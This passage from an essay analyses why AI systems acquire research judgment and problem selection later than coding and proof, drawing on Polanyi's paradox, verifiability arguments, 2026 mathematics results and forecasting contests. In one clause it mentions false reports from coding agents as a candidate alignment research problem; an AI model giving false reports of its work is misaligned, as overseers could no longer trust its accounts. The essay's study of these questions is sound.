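Autor prefers a different explanation, which he calls Polanyi's paradox. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and a programmer can't write instructions for a task that nobody can explain. Payroll has explicit rules, but there are none for cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl, recognising a bird from a glimpse or, another of Autor's examples, developing a hypothesis. This also accounts for Moravec's observation, because people invented arithmetic and logic as explicit rules but never wrote down the rules for walking.

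Research judgment fits this description well. The leader of the hypothetical probe project could explain why the experiment needed another comparison group, but probably not what made them think of it. As long as programmers wrote every rule by hand, machines seemed likely to acquire judgment very late.

Learning from examples weakened the paradox. Autor gives the example of a program that recognises chairs. A rule requiring legs, a seat and a back misses many chairs, and a looser rule includes tables. A learning system works out from a large set of labelled pictures which features go with the label, so nobody has to state the rule. In 2014 Autor still had doubts. A chair is made for sitting on, and a system trained only to recognise shapes might classify a traffic cone as a chair. Some computer scientists suspected that such systems would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions.

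Language models have since learned to write a persuasive paragraph, which was on Autor's list of tasks that people understand only tacitly. GPT-4.1 learned from past results to predict which research ideas would work, without being given a rule. A skill that people can't explain can therefore be automated if there are good examples of it. Such examples may be harder to get for research judgment, because safety researchers judging proposals independently agreed barely more often than chance, whereas people agree about what counts as a chair. Missing the exceptions would also do more harm in research, where an unusual project can matter more than many ordinary ones.

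Autor describes rearranging the work so that it needs less human skill as another way around the paradox. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, built warehouse robots that carry whole shelves to human workers, so the robots never have to pick out or grasp an object. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers likewise needed less judgment because people had already chosen the problem and decided how to score the results.

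### What a machine can check

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* (2025) that people can automate a task with hand-written software if they can specify it, and with trained software if they can verify the result. A model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each.

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), states the idea as a law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei breaks verifiability into five conditions:

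1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

Fast and accurate checks let training make many small, useful adjustments to a model. Coding tasks with good tests meet most of the conditions, and proofs in a formal language meet the first four. Choosing a research problem meets none of them. Wei gives the example of the claim that people should eat only bison and broccoli, which is easy to make but would take years to test.

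Satisfying the fourth condition with expert opinion takes a lot of expert time. Suppose researchers working alone pick the better of two safety proposals 62% of the time, the accuracy implied by their rate of agreement. A developer would need more than 40 independent judgments for the majority to be right 95% of the time. At six minutes per proposal, experts would spend over eight hours reading to score one comparison. Even then, the extra judgments wouldn't correct a mistake that the researchers share.

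Africa applies similar reasoning to alignment research and thinks five properties decide how soon AI takes over a task. Training the invented team's probe does well on all five. A score shows whether it worked, the instructions are precise, the result arrives quickly, there are many published examples, and the task needs only machine learning. Deciding whether false reports from coding agents deserve a year of work does badly on all five. The answer depends on how companies will use agents as well as on how models behave, and it may not become clear until long after the year is over.

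Africa observes that the five properties tend to go together, and *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary jobs. A language model rated 17,951 job tasks for how easily developers could train AI on them, using eight properties that included how objectively the result can be verified and how often feedback arrives. One underlying factor explained 69% of the variation. Computing and mathematical occupations had the highest average of any occupational group, at 56 out of 100. Mid-level positions averaged 43 and executives 34, the lowest of any seniority level. These scores are a model's estimates of what AI could learn, so they show what the verifiability explanation predicts but don't test it.

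Some work, such as defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to test for it, falls between the probe and the choice of problem. Once someone has written the test, running it is easy, but the result doesn't show whether the definition captured the original concern. Africa thinks that tools for turning such definitions into testable predictions would make this work much easier to automate. A task's place in the order can therefore change.

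Some of the evidence for Wei's law is weaker than it looks. Wei notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that most of them are easy to check. But Wei also says that a benchmark that doesn't meet the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so popular benchmarks include few of the tasks that could have contradicted the law. The evidence for Moravec's paradox has much the same problem.

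In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that AI systems improve themselves most where a formal verifier checks the results and least where a model assesses its own work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), another survey, reports that training on long tasks tends to stall or collapse when rewards are rare and individual steps are hard to check.

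The law is weakest at explaining skills that models acquired without an easy check. Language models can explain jokes and judge philosophical arguments fairly well, though no test suite exists for either. Part of the reason is that predicting text is itself a checkable task, since each prediction can be compared with the actual next word in the document. Karpathy accepts that other skills can come from imitation, or carry over from tasks that models can practise, but considers these routes less dependable. If they became dependable, models could acquire judgment before anyone found an easy way to check it.

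Better ways to check research may also become available. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable judge of research quality could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning, because models currently seem better at criticising research than at producing it. Chen, Wang and Qu point out that a judge can only evaluate the research it receives, so someone must first decide what deserves evaluation. A perfect judge could have shown the invented team that its probe was detecting the wrong thing, but it would not have given the leader the idea of studying false reports.

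### A few dozen projects in a career

A researcher who starts one or two projects a year for 30 years chooses 30 to 60 projects. It may take months or years to find out whether each choice was right. Other people's experience helps only partly, because failed projects often go unpublished and papers rarely record why their authors chose one question over another.

Models can get far more feedback on coding than on choosing research projects. If a developer has 10,000 programming tasks and a model attempts each one 500 times, that produces five million scored attempts. If a researcher chooses 50 projects in a career, it would take 100,000 researchers their whole careers to make as many choices.

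*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system that automatically builds machine learning research tasks for training agents. It produced 555 working tasks, and GPT-5 attempted each up to 256 times. GPT-5 improved on the starting solution consistently in 175 tasks, sometimes in 185, and never in 195. The 185 tasks with mixed results are especially useful for training because a model can learn from the difference between its successes and its failures. No comparable system generates research problems along with a score for their importance.

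If data and feedback determine the order in which AI learns skills, it should learn to choose good experiments before it learns to choose good projects. The main objection is that people acquire judgment from a few dozen projects, learning a lot from each one as well as from advisers and colleagues. The shortage of examples is therefore an obstacle only because current training methods need far more of them than a person does. Even that need may be modest, since GPT-4.1's training on research outcomes used only 6,000 pairs of ideas.

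Some of the missing data already exists. Developers have trained models on published results and citations, and laboratories' agent logs could supply what papers leave out. The agents that worked on ten alignment failures wrote down each method before testing it, so their records contain reasons and failures as well as successes. Companies can also record people's work, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite reports that Meta has begun capturing employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screenshots to train agents for office work. When projects take little effort to carry out, a laboratory can also try ones it would once have rejected and find out what it would have missed.

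Logs will probably help experimental taste first, because most of them record choices of method where someone else supplied both the problem and the score. Collecting more logs doesn't shorten the wait to learn whether a problem mattered, and by the time that is known, the models may have changed too much for the lesson to apply. Agents may also fail to learn from their own records. Chen, Wang and Qu mention a finding called "scientific amnesia", in which agents' behaviour improves from one research campaign to the next but they accumulate no knowledge of method.

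### Matching the explanations to the order

The table compares each explanation's prediction with what AI could do by late 2026. The entries for Polanyi's paradox describe its original form, in which programmers write the rules by hand.

| Explanation | Coding | Proof | Experiment design | Problem selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's paradox | Early | Early | Early, unless it rests on older abilities | Early, unless it rests on older abilities |
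| Polanyi's paradox | Late | Early to check, late to find | Late | Late |
| Verifiability | Early | Early | Early with a score, late without | Last |
| Scarce data and slow feedback | Early | After coding | After coding | Last |
| Observed | AI writes most code at some laboratories | AI makes new discoveries | Best model ahead of experts on scored tasks | Models mostly behind people |

Moravec's paradox implies that AI should learn all four skills early, unless judgment is older than it looks, and Polanyi's implies that it should learn nearly all of them late, so neither explains the order. Problem selection could come last because its results are hard to verify or because there is little data to learn from, and formal proof helps separate these explanations. People have written far less formal proof than code, so if progress depended on the supply of human examples, AI should have learned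 proof much later. In March 2026, Africa tentatively expected well-specified mathematical work to trail machine learning experiments by 6 to 12 months, but AI disproved the unit distance conjecture the same year. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can generate its own practice and doesn't need many human examples.

Machine learning research supports the same conclusion. Models are much better at choosing experiments than at designing evaluations, even though they can read the same literature for both. The amount of published work on each may differ, but the more obvious difference is that a computer can score the experiments, while only people can judge the evaluations.

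Verifiability therefore fits the observed order best. Slow feedback is partly the same explanation, since speed is one of Wei's conditions for verifiability. Slow feedback is also probably the main reason problem selection is so hard to check. If verifiability explains the order, then the order depends on what people find ways to check, and an early, reliable sign of which alignment problems matter could let machines learn problem selection sooner. That dependence may be one reason forecasts of the order in which machines will acquire skills have so often failed.

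## Earlier predictions that creativity and judgment would be automated last

Predictions that machines would lack creativity are older than working computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. The University of St Andrews' *Ada Lovelace* quotes her remark that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to do. She wrote that it could follow a mathematical analysis but not anticipate new truths.

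Lovelace was warning against exaggerated claims for one machine. Scientific American points out that she also thought it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the rules of harmony in a form it could use. Her argument depends on people writing every instruction, so it gives little reason to expect the same limit in a machine that learns from examples.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat everyone at chess would not be only a chess program (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). He thought it would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which only played chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

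Hofstadter later responded, "so what?" In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he objects that Deep Blue explains nothing about how people play chess. He had wanted AI to explain the human mind since early in his career, so he didn't make up this objection afterwards as an excuse. But his prediction was about what chess programs could do, and it was wrong.

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations. They considered about 47% of US employment at risk over the next decade or two, according to Lewis Silkin's *The 702 jobs at risk of being replaced by robots* (2013), and expected displaced workers to need creative and social skills. In slides, Osborne names social intelligence, creativity and perception as the expected bottlenecks and adds that handling objects in unstructured surroundings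 is hard to automate. One sketch shows the risk falling as jobs require more creativity, from court clerk to biologist to fashion designer.

### The order reversed

In April 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote about DALL-E 2, the company's new program for generating images from text descriptions. He recalled that a decade earlier people had expected AI to affect physical work first, then cognitive work, and "maybe someday" creative work. He concluded, "It now looks like it's going to go in the opposite order" (The Decoder). In October 2023 he told an audience that ten years earlier he would not have predicted GPT-4 (Fortune, 2023).

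Altman's account simplifies what experts believed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed machine learning researchers on when AI would outperform people at various activities. The forecasts were 2024 for translation, 2026 for high-school essays, 2027 for driving a truck, 2031 for retail work, 2049 for writing a bestselling book and 2053 for surgery. Physical and mental work are mixed throughout that list, but the researchers expected AI to surpass people at writing a bestseller 22 years after driving a truck, which fits the belief Altman described.

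They also gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at all tasks within 45 years, including proving theorems and doing AI research. They gave an even chance of all human jobs being automated within 120 years. A machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job, so the 75-year difference suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. In a follow-up survey from late 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2060, and forecasts for several nearer milestones had moved earlier.

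| Prediction | Order | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelace, 1843: the engine originates nothing | Right about the engine, wrong if extended to all computers | None given |
| Hofstadter, 1979: unbeatable chess needs general intelligence | Wrong | None given |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013: creative work resists automation | Wrong for many creative tasks, undecided for whole occupations | Runs to about 2033 |
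| Grace and colleagues, 2017: essays by 2026, a bestseller by 2049 | Mostly undecided | Essays came early, and most other dates are still ahead |
| Altman, 2022: creative work first, physical work last | Right so far | None given |

### Mathematics in 2026

A new proof of an old conjecture is hard to dismiss as imitation. In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) stated that there was no generally accepted case of AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, except in narrow domains where discovery means searching a fixed space. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture.

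The problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The best arrangement anyone knew was a rescaled square grid, with about

*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs,

where *C* is a constant. The extra exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ stays fixed however large *n* becomes. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

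The grid construction uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose richer symmetries create more unit distances. Number theorists already had the tools to show that such systems exist, but did not expect them to matter in plane geometry. The number theorist Arul Shankar credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". On whether the proof taught people something new about the problem, the mathematician Thomas Bloom answers with "a moderated yes".

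In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results, whose solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total at an existing model's prices. Days later, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) argued that models were still not better than all humans at all of mathematics, because if they were, their speed would have led to a flood of results. He also noted that for nearly all the most famous problems they had solved, the models had found counterexamples rather than proofs.

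Gowers expected these observations to become outdated quickly, and they did. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. OpenAI's models then proved the famous local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, and in November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem.

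That month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge and Claude had written the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that independent checks confirmed it the next day.

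*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him, making dozens of surprising contributions, including working out how long a chain of constructions the argument needed. So Claude supplied much of the invention, but a person chose the problem and the initial direction.

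### Who asked the questions

People also chose the other famous problems. OpenAI staff were testing a model on a collection of Erdős problems that included the unit distance problem. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that a colleague suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge, who gave it to Claude. OpenAI took on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, after its researchers heard rumours that two other Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort used about 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars.

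The approach to Navier–Stokes came from two people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Scientific American. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had learned of the direction from his work with Alpöge.

People have usually considered a famous problem important for decades before a model solves it. Solving it shows great skill at proof, and sometimes at finding an approach, but gives little evidence either way about whether the model could have recognised the problem as important, since nobody asked it to.

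Choosing a problem also means guessing whether it can be solved, and when attempts are easy to make, trying many problems can replace that judgment. After OpenAI named its ten problems, two publicly available models also proved one of the ten results, the existence of non-sofic groups, in ordinary chat sessions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, concludes that the barrier is often just asking the right question. OpenAI had found its ten problems by trying many open ones, which takes computing power more than taste.

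In one result from August, AI came closer to choosing its own question. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. According to Anthropic, Claude began by generating and trying 650 ideas. Over two sessions it arrived at a new lower bound, a more modest result related to the hypothesis. Settling for a useful result within reach is part of good research judgment, although Claude was still working on a problem Sumner had named.

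Machines have also helped to pose questions. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a machine learning analysis that revealed an unexpected link between algebraic and geometric properties of knots. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) describes LeanConjecturer, which generated over 12,000 candidate conjectures from 40 files of existing mathematics. About 3,700 of them were valid and non-trivial.

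Importance is much harder to filter for. Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, report that simply asking a model for a major conjecture tends to produce rewordings of famous ones, natural extensions of known theory, or grand claims without a new idea. Their own system works in three stages:

1. It searches for areas of mathematics where partial results and unexplained regularities suggest that a larger conjecture is waiting.
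2. It rates each candidate for how fundamental, novel and significant it would be.
3. It translates the candidate into Lean and checks that the statement is well formed, that the existing library does not already settle it and that an automatic prover cannot dispose of it.

All 20 candidates they tested passed the Lean checks. But a false or pointless statement could pass too, since an automatic prover would also fail to prove it. The evidence that the candidates are important therefore comes from the second-stage ratings. A stronger test would be whether mathematicians work on a conjecture and find that it changes their field.

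*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* describes a more demanding test, which is to build a hypothetical system called MathZero that would start with only the foundations of mathematics and have to rediscover the rest. MathZero couldn't learn from the literature which ideas are important. If it arrived at prime numbers and groups because they made other problems easier, that would be good evidence that machines can choose what to study.

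### Forecasting contests

Forecasting world events takes judgment because the evidence is incomplete and often conflicting. But a forecast eventually gets a clear score, unlike the choice of a research problem.

In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he considered them close to top human performance. He had doubted that models could produce insights near the frontier of knowledge until they solved open mathematical problems. He now works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has an interest in the question. But the news agency AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, in September 2026.

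Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the cup, also compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' average lead per question in each season:

| Season | Human lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

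The summer lead is far too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot, so people still have some advantage. The bots' result also depends on selecting good bots, because a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

A straight line through the first four seasons would have predicted a human lead of about 30 points by spring 2026. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recalls that people who extended the trend on another benchmark, ForecastBench, had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. The two benchmarks measured much the same skill, but their trends pointed in opposite directions, so a forecast of when AI will acquire research judgment may depend on which benchmark's trend is extended.

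These contests don't test the ability to choose questions, because someone else writes them, and the questions resolve soon enough to provide regular feedback. If verifiability determines the order in which AI acquires skills, AI should acquire the judgment these contests test before it acquires problem selection.

Good forecasters can also overlook evidence beyond what a question states. In an example that Mowshowitz reproduces, Claude gave a 0.05% chance that a particular level of effort would prove the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days. Its largest error was not treating the question itself as a hint that a proof might already exist.

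### Remembered failures and moving definitions

Human forecasters also expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved for longer. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050, and that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. As late as July, Metaculus projected a date in the 2040s, which had moved to 2035 just before the announcement. One event surprised all of these forecasters, so their forecasts should not be counted as independent failures. Events given a 10% chance should also happen about one time in ten, so the superforecasters' estimate was not necessarily wrong.

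Famous failed predictions are a poor sample of all predictions. Someone who had predicted every January from 1980 that no AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis that year would have been right 46 times before being wrong in 2026, but nobody would have written about the correct predictions. Optimistic predictions have also failed, such as Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which took 40. Surveys such as Grace and colleagues' are better evidence because they fix the list of tasks in advance, but most of the dates predicted in that survey are still in the future.

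Deep Blue won at chess without the abilities people use, which Hofstadter had assumed a machine would need. AI might likewise choose good research problems without anything people would recognise as taste, by trying thousands and filtering the findings, much as Leike suggests.

Another danger is that people will define judgment as whatever machines can't yet do. In his 2022 post, Altman described DALL-E 2 as an example of a world where good ideas, rather than specific skills, limit what people can do. By May 2026, a model had produced a good idea about unit distances, and in its announcement OpenAI described the human role as choosing "the problems that matter". In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) urge mathematicians to turn from priority and publication records towards understanding, judgment and vision.

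*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) turns this shifting boundary into a rule for reviewers. When judging a paper as human work, they should subtract whatever standard AI tools could reproduce and credit the rest, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating concepts. The rule may be a sensible way to award credit, but it could never fail as a prediction, because anything AI tools learn to reproduce is no longer counted. Guo published these examples in August, and by November Claude had supplied what looks like a decisive observation in the Riemann proof.

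Hamming put problem selection at the centre of great research in 1986, when no computer was close to doing it, so the skill is not just whatever machines have yet to automate. The prediction that AI will acquire it last can therefore be tested and could prove false, provided forecasters keep to a definition like his. The timing matters too. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, starts from the premise that AI will soon be superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics, which may include choosing the questions. For alignment, Africa forecast in March 2026 that research taste would not be substantially automated within 18 months, which can be checked in September 2027.
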